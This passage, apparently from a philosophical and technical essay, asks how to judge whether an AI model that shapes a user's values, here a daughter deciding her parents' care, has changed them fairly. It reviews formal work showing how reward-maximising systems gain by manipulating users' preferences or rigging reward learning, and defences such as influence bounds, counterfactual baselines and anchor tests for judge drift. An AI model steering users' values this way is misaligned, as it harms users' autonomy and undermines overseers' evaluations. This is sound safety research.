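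From this Vavova draws the principle that you must revise your confidence in a belief, as far as you can, to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about it. An independent reason doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments and evidence you had for it. Being mistaken includes having formed the belief irrationally or unreliably, as well as believing something false. She contrasts this with a stricter principle, which requires you to lower your confidence unless you have independent reason to think that you are *not* mistaken. The stricter principle leads to general scepticism, because nobody has independent proof that they aren't a brain in a vat.

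The sceptic about value change comes close to the stricter principle, since the regress starts from the mere possibility that an AI system has influenced a judge. Under Vavova's principle, that possibility alone does not require Ruth to change her mind. Her situation would be different if she learned that the company had been running an experiment in which a random half of its users had an assistant that steered them towards paid care. She could not then use her belief that the care home is obviously right for her parents as evidence that she was in the other half. She could, however, point out that she had visited two care homes and asked about fees before she first opened the app, if that is true and somebody remembers it.

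The independent reasons can come from the same source as the influence, which is one of the best points in favour of self-correction. Vavova imagines that Cohen learned in a psychology class at Oxford how charismatic teachers sway their students. He may use that knowledge to assess his situation because it does not rest on his view of the disputed distinction. Similarly, if the assistant once explained to Ruth how salesmen use flattery, she can use the explanation to look for flattery in the transcripts. But she can't rely in the same way on its account of how guilt distorts people's sense of duty, because she and her brother disagree about whether her own sense of duty was only guilt.

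Vavova writes about beliefs, and values are a harder case because people dispute whether a value can be mistaken at all. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that extend this kind of doubt to values. They begin with someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that he was given a pill designed to make him believe it. The belief might still be true, but he no longer has grounds for it. Some philosophers argue that natural selection shaped our values in roughly the way the pill shaped his belief, because it favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. In Ruth's case we can avoid the question of whether values are correct, because she needs to assess her belief that the process by which she reached her December view was fair. Vavova's principle applies directly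 to that belief.

Dale and Saad also show why the extent of an influence matters. If an argument undermines only a few of our values, we can use the rest to correct them, but an argument that undermines all of them also undermines any standard we might choose for the correction, since choosing a standard is itself a value judgment. Vavova reaches a similar limit. She imagines a Cohen whose beliefs all rest on the one distinction. To assess himself independently, he would have to set aside everything he believes, which would leave him nothing to make the assessment with. Her principle therefore doesn't require him to revise his beliefs. She adds that global error may still be worth worrying about, though her principle gives no guidance on it.

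So the rule for self-correction is usable as long as the influence is local. If the assistant changed only what Ruth thinks daughters owe, she can still examine the year using her memory, her knowledge of her brother's character and her dislike of people who manipulate others. If it changed what she finds persuasive on every subject, the rule no longer applies, but she wouldn't notice that she had lost anything. Under this rule, a finding that assistants like hers often shift people's views on family duty would matter much more to Ruth than the general truth that anyone can be influenced.

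Many cases will lie in between. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls them gray cases, where learning about an influence on a belief is worrying but doesn't justify giving the belief up. Yarandi argues that the discovery can still give the person a practical reason to act. Ruth's position in December is probably gray. She has no email from the researchers, but she has a year of transcripts, and her brother says she has started to talk like her phone. She doesn't have to drop her new view because of this evidence, but it would be odd for her to do nothing.

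### A constraint that asks the person at the end

Some researchers want to build reflective endorsement into AI systems. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems inevitably shape what their users want, so designers should govern that influence. They extend an earlier formal model of changing preferences. At each step of an interaction, their model tracks the state of the world, the user's preferences and beliefs, what the AI does and how it presents things. The user's preferences have several layers, from passing wants up to abstract values. The system is supposed to promote her well-being, but only through policies that respect constraints on how it changes her.

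The constraint on reflective endorsement is

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

θ_T is the person's preference state at the end of the period. D_refl measures how dissatisfied she is with the whole trajectory when she judges it from that state. It is high if she would prefer some readily available revision of what happened. The designers choose ε_refl, the amount of dissatisfaction they will tolerate.

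There are good reasons to ask the later self. A patient may hate her physiotherapy in March and be grateful for it in June, and a man who enjoys four hours of video clips on a Sunday may wish on Monday that he had gone for a walk. A system that counted only momentary satisfaction would misjudge both cases. The constraint works as its designers intend here, because neither the exercises nor the clips have changed the standards by which the person later judges them.

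Ruth may be scoring the assistant from a state of mind that the assistant produced. Suppose that dissatisfaction runs from 0 to 10 and the designers tolerate anything up to 2. If we had described the coming year to Ruth in January, she might have given it an 8. In December she gives it a 1, and the assistant passes. She would give it a 1 whether she had thought everything through with the assistant's help or the assistant had slowly taught her to hear duty as guilt. An assistant can lower the score by serving her better or by changing her until she likes what she got. The formula doesn't distinguish between these, and the second may be easier for a system searching for low-scoring policies to find.

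Kanwal and Tran say that designers could instead require endorsement over a window of time, or use a measure of regret that discounts some moments. Moving the window does not remove the difficulty. If it covers October to December, the steering may already have changed Ruth's values before the window opens. If it goes back to January, it includes Ruth's old self, who will object even to a change she came to fairly. Nobody observes θ directly, either. In their model the system infers it from the person's behaviour, feedback and language, so the assistant whose influence is in question may also be estimating whether Ruth endorses that influence.

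They add four constraints to endorsement, each of which catches something endorsement misses. *Epistemic integrity* requires that the factual errors behind a person's preferences not be expected to grow. It would rule out an assistant that told Ruth false stories about daughters who ruined their lives by staying at home. It applies only to factual error, not moral disagreement, so it would not rule out an assistant that said nothing false and merely praised one sort of answer.

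*Inner coherence* limits the total conflict over time between the layers of a person's preferences. This protects someone whose app feeds her cravings at the expense of her plans. But conflict is a poor sign of corruption in a case like Ruth's. If she reached her view honestly, she probably spent much of the summer torn between her parents and her work. A very thorough conversion might have spared her that conflict, and would then score better than honest reflection.

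The constraint that comes closest to testing the process is *bounded influence*. It compares the person's expected preferences under the AI's actual policy, π, with those under a baseline policy, π₀:

Δθ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

The distance Δθ(t) must stay below a limit δ_max at every step, and the sum of the distances over all steps must stay within a budget B. Because this test compares Ruth with a path she did not take, her final approval is not enough to satisfy it. The test depends on choosing a suitable baseline, which Kanwal and Tran leave open, though they suggest minimal intervention for some settings and a human tutor for education.

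Even with a baseline, the constraint measures how far a person has moved, not whether she was moved fairly, so a small dishonest push passes and a large honest change may fail. It also counts a lasting change again at every step. If Ruth moves 2 units away from the baseline in the first month and stays there, she uses 24 units of the budget over twelve monthly steps, although she has changed her mind only once. Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but the formula as written caps the distance from the baseline at each step, so a sudden jump to just under the limit would pass.

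Under Kanwal and Tran's last constraint, *empowerment*, the system should keep the person's options open when it is unsure what she really wants, and avoid narrowing her ability to think differently later. They give no formula for this constraint, unlike the other four. They do not claim that their five constraints are the only correct ones, and say that someone must still decide which changes count as improvements.

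### What endorsement is worth as evidence

Ruth's approval still tells us something if steered people approve less often than people who changed fairly. Let L stand for a legitimate change, C for a corrupted one, and E for the person's endorsement of it. By Bayes' theorem,

P(L | E) = P(E | L) × P(L) / [P(E | L) × P(L) + P(E | C) × P(C)]

Suppose the panel begins undecided, so P(L) and P(C) are both 0.5, and people endorse 90% of legitimate changes. If they also endorse 90% of corrupted ones, Ruth's approval leaves the panel at 0.5, as in the sceptic's example of an assistant trained on ratings. If they endorse only 30% of corrupted changes, her approval raises the probability that the change is legitimate to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. The table adds two other rates and shows what the panel should think if Ruth declines to endorse the change.

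| Share of corrupted changes that people endorse | Chance the change was legitimate if Ruth endorses it | If she does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

In the bottom row, steering is so effective that only one in a hundred steered people still has doubts, compared with one in ten people who changed fairly. Lingering doubts would then be evidence of a fair change. Enthusiasm would be weak evidence of steering, so a panel that treated it as proof of a fair process would be mistaken.

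For self-correction, this means that a test is informative only if corruption would make people more likely to fail it. A related idea in the philosophy of knowledge, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls sensitivity, is that you know something only if you would not have believed it had it been false. Believing that a guru is reliable because he says so fails this condition, since he would say so even if he weren't. Alvin Goldman points out that some faulty sources can be detected. If our eyesight went wrong at random, we would soon notice, because we would keep seeing things that contradicted one another, but if it went wrong consistently, we might never suspect it. If an assistant pushed Ruth towards the care home on Monday and away from it on Tuesday, she would have contradictions to puzzle over and might well work out the cause. Steady pressure in one direction would not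 leave her with such contradictions.

Asking Ruth the same thing repeatedly therefore adds very little, because her approval on Tuesday is hardly independent of her approval on Monday. Passing two independent tests, each as good as the one in the top row, would raise the probability that a change was legitimate from 0.5 to 0.9. Better tests would check for something that steering tends to damage. Can she state the case for keeping her parents at home well enough for her brother to recognise it as his? Does she apply her new view of duty to him as well, or does she still think that he should be doing more? If she stops using the assistant for two months, does she still hold the view? A steered person could pass all of these tests, and someone who had thought honestly could fail one. The tests are useful only if steered people pass them at a different rate from people who thought honestly.

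Discovering those rates requires cases where we already know whether the change was legitimate. Lies and drugs provide some clear ones. Slow steering provides few, because people disagree about its cases, and a test that catches liars may miss slow steering. The panel can still make some use of endorsement without knowing the exact rate, which is a partial reply to the sceptic who says this puts us back in the regress. If the panel thinks people are equally likely to endorse 0.9 or 0.3 of corrupted changes, it should work with the average, 0.6. Ruth's approval then raises the chance of a fair change from 0.5 to 0.6. This is weak evidence, but it would be worthless only if the panel were sure of the higher figure.

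### Reversibility, delay and contestation

Ruth has to do something about her parents before anyone settles these questions. The evidence about whether she changed fairly is weak, but she can arrange matters so that a mistake does less harm. Her parents could go to the care home for a six-week trial while she keeps their house. She could wait three months before signing a permanent contract. She could also agree that her brother and her parents may object and get a proper answer before anything becomes final. She can take these steps without judging whether she changed fairly over the past year. They suit the self-correction view, which expects people to get things wrong and find out later. They also apply the idea behind Ammann's test, that people should still be able to slow, stop or redirect a change.

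Delay has a downside, and an example with invented figures shows when it is still worthwhile. Suppose that selling the parents' house by mistake would do Ruth 20 units of harm, and that waiting six months would do her 1. She thinks there is a one in four chance that the assistant steered her. Let q be the chance that, if it did, she will realise this during the six months. Waiting then prevents 0.25 × q × 20, or 5q, units of harm on average, so it is worthwhile if q is more than 0.2.

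The case for waiting depends on q. If the assistant changed what Ruth wants so thoroughly that she will never wish to go back, q is zero, and the delay has drawbacks for her but no benefit. She may even be worse off, since six more months of evening talks could strengthen whatever the first twelve began. The trial at the care home has the same weakness. She can bring her parents home at any time, but she will do so only if part of her still wants to, or still sees a reason to. A rule that the arrangement lapses unless she renews it would also achieve little, because she would be deciding on the basis of the same wishes that are in doubt.

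Contestation is more robust because it doesn't depend on Ruth wanting to reverse the change. Her father can say that he hates the place, and her brother can ask her to explain what changed between January and June. They may notice things that she no longer can. But if they have been using similar assistants, their objections may have faded along with hers, so their silence wouldn't be evidence that all is well. The right to object also needs a time limit, because otherwise her brother could keep Ruth at home indefinitely, even if she reached her view fairly.

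Ruth could have protected herself further by acting before the influence began. In January she could have asked her oldest friend to go through the whole matter with her at the end of the year, and given the friend power to hold up any sale of the house. That would work even if Ruth no longer wanted to turn back. But it would also restrict her choices in December based on what she valued in January, and if she had changed her mind fairly, her friend would be blocking a decision that was Ruth's to make.

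## The view that a no-AI baseline can settle the matter

To decide in December whether to hold up the sale of the house, Ruth's oldest friend needs something to compare Ruth's new values with. Ruth's January values are a poor choice, because a year of her father's falls would have changed her in some way even without AI. Defenders of a no-AI baseline would compare her new values with what she would have cared about by December had the assistant not acted. The assistant made no difference to where she ended up if she would have come to favour the care home anyway, but if she would have kept her parents at home, the family has a reason to find out how it changed her mind.

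Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence relies on the same comparison. Engineers can also use the baseline in advance, by building systems that gain nothing from changing their users. Most of these ideas predate today's assistants. Two proposals about idealised judges date from 2004 and 2012, and the main formal models date from 2020 to 2024.

### A model in which people's values can change

Researchers usually use a Markov decision process to describe a system that learns by trial and error. The process has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a rule giving the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores every step. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. Since the reward function never changes, the model can't represent a user like Ruth.

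Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend it to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S and A are the states and actions, as before. Each θ in Θ is a cognitive state of the person, which covers everything that affects how she evaluates what happens, including her beliefs, moods and values. R_θ is her reward function when she is in cognitive state θ. T gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and her next cognitive state, so an action can change the person as well as her circumstances.

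To define influence, Carroll and colleagues assume that the system could have followed an inaction policy, π_noop, which does nothing at every step. The natural reward evolution is the series of cognitive states the person would then go through, with a probability for each possible series. A policy π influences the person if it changes those probabilities:

P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

Here ξ^θ stands for a whole series of cognitive states. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that best achieves it influences the person. Under this broad definition, an assistant influences Ruth whether it teaches her to read a care contract or flatters her into signing it.

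The model doesn't specify which cognitive state's reward function should be used to evaluate a policy. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the reward function of every cognitive state that the person could reach. Ruth's year is ambiguous in this sense, because the best assistant by her January values would have found her a stairlift and a night carer, while the best one by her December values would have booked visits to care homes.

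### Why influence pays from the third step

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob uses a system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, he rates being shown one at −100. But seeing just one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who then rates being shown each further one at +100. Whenever the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state. We can count doing nothing as 0.

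Suppose the system maximises real-time reward, which means that Bob rates each step by the preferences he has at that step. If it plans only one step ahead, showing him a conspiracy theory scores −100, so it does better to leave him alone. Over two steps, the second showing scores 100 and the total is 0, the same as for inaction. Over n steps the total is 100 × (n − 2), so influencing Bob beats inaction from three steps onwards. A system that plans ten steps ahead gains 800 by turning him into a conspiracy theorist and keeping him one. Bob's later ratings are sincere, and nobody had to program the system to favour conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

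Making the system plan less far ahead fixes the problem for Bob but not for clickbait, which gains an extra click today but lowers the user's trust in the recommendations tomorrow. A system that looks one step ahead will always choose clickbait, while one that looks further ahead will avoid it. But longer plans bring back Bob's problem. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases in which a person can change once and never change back. If the changed person gives a higher long-run average reward than the unchanged person ever could, influence is optimal for any system that plans far enough ahead. For example, if changing someone loses 40 units at the start and then gains one unit per step, the change produces a net gain once the plan extends more than forty steps beyond it.

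The −100 and +100 show that this failure is possible, but not how common it is or whether the influence is wrong. Suppose the system urges a man who hates running to try it, and after one run he loves it for as long as the urging continues. His rewards could be the same as Bob's, yet many people would approve of the system. Carroll and colleagues accept that changing the story in this way can change our judgement while the mathematics stays the same. So a certifier who had the full DR-MDP for Ruth's year might still not know whether her change was legitimate.

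### Whose values should score each step?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system whose users may change. In the table, r(θ, t) is the reward that a user in cognitive state θ gives to step t, and E is the expected value. The user's first and last cognitive states are θ_0 and θ_H, and P_noop(θ, t) is the chance that the user would be in state θ at step t if the system did nothing.

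| Objective | What the system aims for | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Highest E[Σ_t r(θ_t, t)] | The person living through a moment should judge it | It pays to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | Highest E[Σ_t r(θ_H, t)] | People often judge best in hindsight | Only the last self counts, so any change that leaves her pleased can pay, even within one step |
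| Initial reward | Highest E[Σ_t r(θ_0, t)] | If later preferences don't count, there seems to be no point in changing them | Lock-in, and sometimes a miserable later self |
| Natural shifts reward | Highest E[Σ_t Σ_θ P_noop(θ, t) r(θ, t)] | People change without AI, and the selves they would have become should judge | Improvements on the natural course don't count, and the system may still push people off it |
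| Constrained real-time reward | Highest E[Σ_t r(θ_t, t)] among policies that leave the natural reward evolution unchanged | This rules out influence altogether | Few policies qualify, and often only inaction is optimal |
| Myopic reward | Highest E[r(θ_t, t)], one step at a time | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone | Clickbait pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Highest E[Σ_t r(θ_p, t)] for one chosen state θ_p | One set of values is the correct one | Someone has to choose it, and the system may still push people away from it |
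| ParetoUD | A policy at least as good as inaction by every θ, which no other such policy betters for one θ without loss to another | No version of the person does worse than she would without the system | Often only inaction qualifies |

Optimizing for Bob's initial reward function protects him if he starts in his natural state, but not if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers learn that function. In that case, the system will show him conspiracy theories indefinitely. If he returns to his natural state, it will turn him back, even though he then rates that at −100. This lock-in comes from taking Bob's stated preferences seriously. Asking him again every month may not help, because the system keeps him in a state in which he will give the same answer. A therapy chatbot could similarly lock in a patient's unhealthy habits of thought if he approved of them when it first learned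 his preferences.

Natural shifts reward, which turns the no-AI baseline into an objective, improves on this. If Bob started as a conspiracy theorist and the system did nothing, he would be back in his natural state by the second step, so his natural self scores every step after the first. The best policy under this objective is to show him one last conspiracy theory and then stop.

The objective can still give the system a reason to push people, though. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has always wanted to be a poet but does nothing about it, and he would hate being one. Without the AI, he would keep both his ambition and his present life. Every step is therefore scored as that Derek would score it, and he rates poetry highly. The system does best by urging him to become a poet, even though he rates that life at −10 per step once he is living it.

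ParetoUD combines two conditions, Pareto efficiency and what Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability. Under the second, the system's policy must score at least as high as inaction by every reward function the person could come to have. For Bob, a policy that shows him k conspiracy theories scores −100 × k by his natural reward function, and inaction scores 0, so only k = 0 qualifies. In general, a policy is ruled out if it scores below inaction in any cognitive state the person could reach, including states that only the AI's influence would produce. The more the reward functions in those states conflict, the fewer policies qualify.

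Ruth's assistant could still remind her about her father's tablets if every version of her would want the reminder. It couldn't recommend a care home, which is worse than silence by her January values, or keeping her parents at home, which is worse than silence by her December values. So it would have to stay quiet about the question she opened the app to discuss. Carroll and colleagues suggest that where no action is unambiguously good, designers should reconsider whether to build the system at all. That may be right for Bob's system. But Ruth also loses something if nobody helps her think, and that loss can't count as a harm under the criterion because every harm is measured against inaction.

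### Learning what someone wants without steering the answer

All eight objectives assume that the designers know the person's reward functions. But a system often has to learn them from the person while serving her, and it can then gain by choosing what to learn.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate this with a child who will become a banker or a doctor and whose goal is set by the first parent asked. A child who wants to be a banker can expect a reward of 10, and a child who wants to be a doctor a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask, and will ask the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. Suppose asking the mother also took one unit off the reward for either career. The child would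 still ask her, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1, and would waste a unit whichever career was right.

More exactly, let h_m be the history so far, h_n a complete history, and ξ the agent's prior beliefs about its environment. Let e_ρ(h_n) be the average reward function that the learning process ρ arrives at after h_n. The process is unriggable if the sum over complete histories

Σ P(h_n | h_m, π, ξ) × e_ρ(h_n)

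is the same for every policy π. The agent then can't shift what it expects to learn by acting one way rather than another.

If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the child faces even odds whichever parent it asks. But the choice of parent still decides the career whenever the two disagree. Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show how an agent can exploit this kind of influence. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to get the opposite goal while still playing the side it is assigned. Each goal keeps its probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but after the swap the agent only has to lose, which is much easier than winning.

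The stricter property that Armstrong and colleagues recommend is that the process be uninfluenceable. This means that facts outside the agent's control fix the reward function R, and the history only provides evidence about them:

P(R | h_n, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h_n, ξ)

Here μ ranges over the possible environments, and η is a fixed rule that assigns reward functions to environments. If the child knows that the parents agree but not what they think, asking either one reveals the answer. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove that the converse holds, on average, when the set of possible environments is large enough.

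Adding a no-AI baseline can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose we tell an agent to pursue whatever goal is in an envelope an hour from now. It can write the goal itself. If we instead tell it to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope had we never switched it on, it gains nothing by tampering. Under this design, Ruth's assistant would serve the wishes she would have had without it.

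Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid. An agent could ask either parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, then collect money worth 10 to a banker or a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor. Each move lost it 0.1. The counterfactual agent's goal was whatever answer it would have heard if it had walked straight to the mother. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking, so its goal stayed undecided, and it took the money. It scored 4.9 by its own count but −0.1 by the correct goal, while the counterfactual agent fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary agent asked the father, who was nearer, and scored 2.45, while the counterfactual agent scored 5.0.

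The "correct" goal in these tests is the mother's answer because the experimenters made her the baseline and scored both agents by it. If they had picked the father, the ordinary agent would have scored 5.2 for its trip to him. The experiment is useful because it shows that an agent with a fixed baseline will not manipulate its way around it, but it does not help us choose the baseline.

The design also has a practical drawback. Armstrong and colleagues think that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers of an uninfluenceable one have to settle a great deal in advance, even the definitions of "asking" and "parent". People often correct their assistants, and Ruth would want to be able to correct hers.

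### Rewarding an assistant for only some of its effects

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let the system respond to changes in its user but stop it from gaining by them. They call part of the world delicate if its good conditions are hard to specify and deliberate action could easily do harm there. They give a person's political beliefs as an example, and Ruth's sense of what daughters owe would also qualify.

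Their method uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. A system has an incentive to control the delicate state Z when arrows lead from its action to Z and from Z to its reward. The designers delete the arrows into Z, though only in the calculation of the reward, since they can't delete them from the world. The system then rates an action a by its path-specific objective:

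U(π, Z_ā, a)

This is the reward an agent would receive if it took action a and then followed policy π, while Z developed as it would have after a default action ā. An assistant trained this way would be rewarded for finding Ruth a cheap night carer but not for changing her mind about her duty.

In a toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and an ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to get past. When the designers treat the person's position as delicate and calculate the reward as if the person stays put, the short path earns nothing, so the agent takes the long one. In another version, the agent has a one in ten chance of moving at random at each step, so it sometimes knocks the person in by accident. It then takes the short path because the way is clear. Similarly, Ruth's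 assistant would help her book the care home once she wanted it, for whatever reason, but it would have earned no reward by making her want it.

Someone has to supply Z_ā, the natural course of the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate how the state would develop if the system followed a default policy that people trust. Where that is impossible, designers could use a rule of thumb about how the state usually develops, or freeze it at its present value, which is reasonable if it changes little. The choice matters because experiments alone can't identify the quantity in the formula when effects take more than one step. Designers need further assumptions, which they can build into a simulated world but can only guess at for a real one.

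Farquhar and colleagues also ran a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. All three ways of estimating the natural course slowed the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. That result follows partly from how the simulation works, but it illustrates that a system can change people without gaining anything from the change.

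The method is therefore safe only where the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues think political preferences may qualify, because they already withstand pressure from many sides, but they also imagine a user who would be radicalised by the material she finds most interesting. Stability is hard to prove, and Ruth's tiredness in the evenings gives reason to doubt it in her case. An assistant rewarded for being sympathetic might, as a side effect, teach her to hear duty as guilt. Knowing that the assistant had a path-specific objective should make her family less suspicious of it, but they would still have to find out what it did.

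### Deliberators whom the AI never influenced

Without an assistant, Ruth might have been exhausted, badly informed and short of people to talk to, so some writers prefer a baseline in which people judge under better conditions. The best-known proposal, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), concerns what a very powerful AI should aim at. The AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and "had grown up farther together", and then act on the wishes that agree. Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so there is a clear sense in which Fred wants box B. The proposal extends this idea from what people would want if they had the facts to what they would want if they had also thought more and grown morally.

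Yudkowsky names three ways such an extrapolation can go wrong, all of which could arise with Ruth. *Spread* is unpredictability, which would be high if Ruth's conclusion depended on which friend called on a bad night. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when she would regret either choice. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to her present self. When spread is high, he wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. He would also make it easier for extrapolated wishes to block an action than to require one.

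Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life, nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. Once Ruth has heard her brother's argument and rejected it, he may not claim that the real Ruth would keep their parents at home. Yudkowsky also rejects extrapolating what someone would decide alone in a padded cell, because people become better partly through one another. A version of his proposal for certifying value change would keep the deliberators away from the AI under judgment while letting them interact with each other.

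In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to make a similar idea precise. Indirect normativity means specifying a process that would identify good values instead of listing the values. According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, the AI's goal in Christiano's scheme is whatever utility function a mathematical model of a human brain would come up with. The definition can be exact even if nobody can compute the answer, just as the number of primes below 2^(2^100) is definite though nobody has counted them. Christiano claimed only that this was, as far as he knew, the first precise goal that wasn't obviously terrible, and he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

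The deliberators are hypothetical, so the assistant has never talked to them, which seems to be what is needed to stop the regress of certifiers. But somebody has to build the model they live in. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that every model of a brain is wrong in some respect, and a small error could matter a great deal after long reflection. *extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that the scheme leaves the extrapolation to simulated people without working out how to do it. Yudkowsky himself grants that the programmers must choose the starting procedure. Different reasonable procedures might all lead to the same conclusion, or each might lead to a different one that looks right by its own standards. If Ruth's brother and her best friend would start from different procedures, the dispute about Ruth becomes a dispute about which procedure to run.

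### Is the natural course a good one?

The simpler baseline is only Ruth's life as it would have gone without the assistant. But a person's values can also go wrong without AI. Without the assistant, Ruth's brother might have spent the year telling her that a good daughter doesn't complain, until she gave up her job and believed she had wanted to. If the assistant helped her see through this, it helped her by moving her far from her baseline. Dale and Saad raise a similar doubt about the common assumption in AI research that AI systems should follow human preferences, since sadists have preferences too. Yudkowsky worries that people alive today may look like barbarians to their descendants, as supporters of slavery look to us. A rule that kept everyone's values on the course they would have taken without AI would preserve such errors too.

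The comparison can also miss bad influence. Suppose the assistant told Ruth false stories about daughters who ruined their lives, but her father's falls would have brought her to the same view at the same time anyway. Her values follow the natural course exactly, so by Carroll and colleagues' definition the assistant did not influence them. But it deceived her, and under Ammann's test that would count against the process by which she reached her view.

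So a departure from the no-AI baseline is neither necessary nor sufficient for a value change to be illegitimate. A large departure is still evidence of illegitimacy if lies and flattery tend to move people further than honest conversation does.

### Which world lacks the AI?

"Had the assistant not acted" can mean several things. If only Ruth's app had given no advice, her husband would still have used his and talked to her over dinner. If her assistant had never existed, she would probably have used a competitor's and might have received much the same advice. If nobody had AI, her job, her brother's letters and the care home's brochure might have been different. Ruth could end up with different values in each case. Newey's objection to Williams applies here too, since people will tend to pick the history that supports the verdict they already favour.

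Carroll and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming an inaction policy exists, though they acknowledge that it is hard to say what it would be in practice. For a video recommender, it might mean showing clips in date order. But if Ruth has talked to an assistant every evening since January, its sudden silence in June would shock her, so silence would not be a neutral default.

The problem gets worse as more people use these systems. When only a few people have an assistant, the world without it is close to the actual one, and other people's lives show roughly what it is like. Once nearly everyone has one, the ideas Ruth would have picked up from friends and newspapers have also passed through AI systems. Switching off her own assistant would then remove only one of the routes by which AI reaches her. If the baseline is Ruth without her assistant, the comparison could show no change because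 the shared influence had moved both versions of her by the same amount.

### Who would estimate it?

Even with an agreed baseline, nobody can observe what Ruth would have decided that December without the assistant. Statistics about other people give only limited help. Suppose we knew that 30 percent of daughters in her position would choose a care home without an assistant, and that 45 percent do so with one. The assistant then changed the decision of at least 15 in every 100 daughters, or a third of those who chose a care home. It may have changed more, because it may also have persuaded some daughters against a care home. At the extreme, all 45 who chose one could have decided differently without it. The chance that it changed the decision of a daughter who chose a care home, as Ruth did, therefore lies anywhere between one third and certainty. Collecting the same figures from millions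 of people wouldn't narrow that range. A regulator could use them to establish that the assistant influences people's decisions, but Ruth's family couldn't use them to establish whether it had influenced hers.

To narrow the range, someone has to model Ruth in particular. Her friend could do this from memory, but a year of listening to Ruth may have changed what the friend remembers. An AI system could build a more detailed model, and the natural source would be the year of transcripts, since Ruth has never told anyone else so much about herself. But the assistant may already have changed her by the time she wrote much of what they contain. If by March she was calling her sense of duty "guilt", a model trained on what she wrote that month would give the same habit to the imagined Ruth who never used the assistant, and would predict that she would have chosen the care home anyway.

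## The view that frozen references and shielded judges can serve as anchors

The assistant cannot have influenced a file that the hospital closed before Ruth opened the app, though it may have influenced a model built from her transcripts. Some people therefore look to frozen references like this file, or to shielded judges who have kept away from AI, as external anchors. Shielded judges are still mostly an idea, but engineers can use frozen references to check automated judges, and researchers have used unchanged items to track human judges over weeks and months.

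### How an old case can show that the judge has changed

Suppose the hospital ethics panel approved 60 of the 100 value changes it examined in 2024, and 75 of 100 in 2026. More people may now be reaching their views fairly, or the panel may have become more lenient. We can't tell which from the new cases, because both the cases and the panel may have changed.

So the chair takes the 100 files from 2024, removes the names and mixes them in with the new ones. If the panel again approves about 60 of the old files, it is judging much as it did before, and the rise comes from the new cases. If it approves 75 of them, the panel has changed, since the files are the same. This is called judge drift, a change over time in how a judge rates an unchanged item.

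The method works even when the same assistant has influenced more than one panel. If it had made this panel and a second panel equally lenient, the two would agree, but their verdicts would now differ from those of 2024.

### Li's anchor test

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, developed a version of this for companies that use one language model to score the answers of another. When the average score falls, the product may have got worse, or the supplier of the judge may have updated it without telling anyone. Li's remedy is an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people scored before the monitoring began. At regular intervals the current judge scores one anchor again, picked at random. If y is the judge's score for the anchor and h is the human score, both between 0 and 1, the gap statistic is

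g = (y − h + 1) / 2

It equals 0.5 when the judge agrees with the people and is lower when the judge is harsher. Li also calculates q₀, the judge's initial average gap over the whole anchor set. The product never answers the anchor items again, so a decline in the product can't affect g.

One low gap proves little, because a judge may be harsher on some anchors than on others. Li therefore accumulates evidence by betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the judge has become harsher. Each anchor multiplies her money by

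e = 1 + λ × (q₀ − g)

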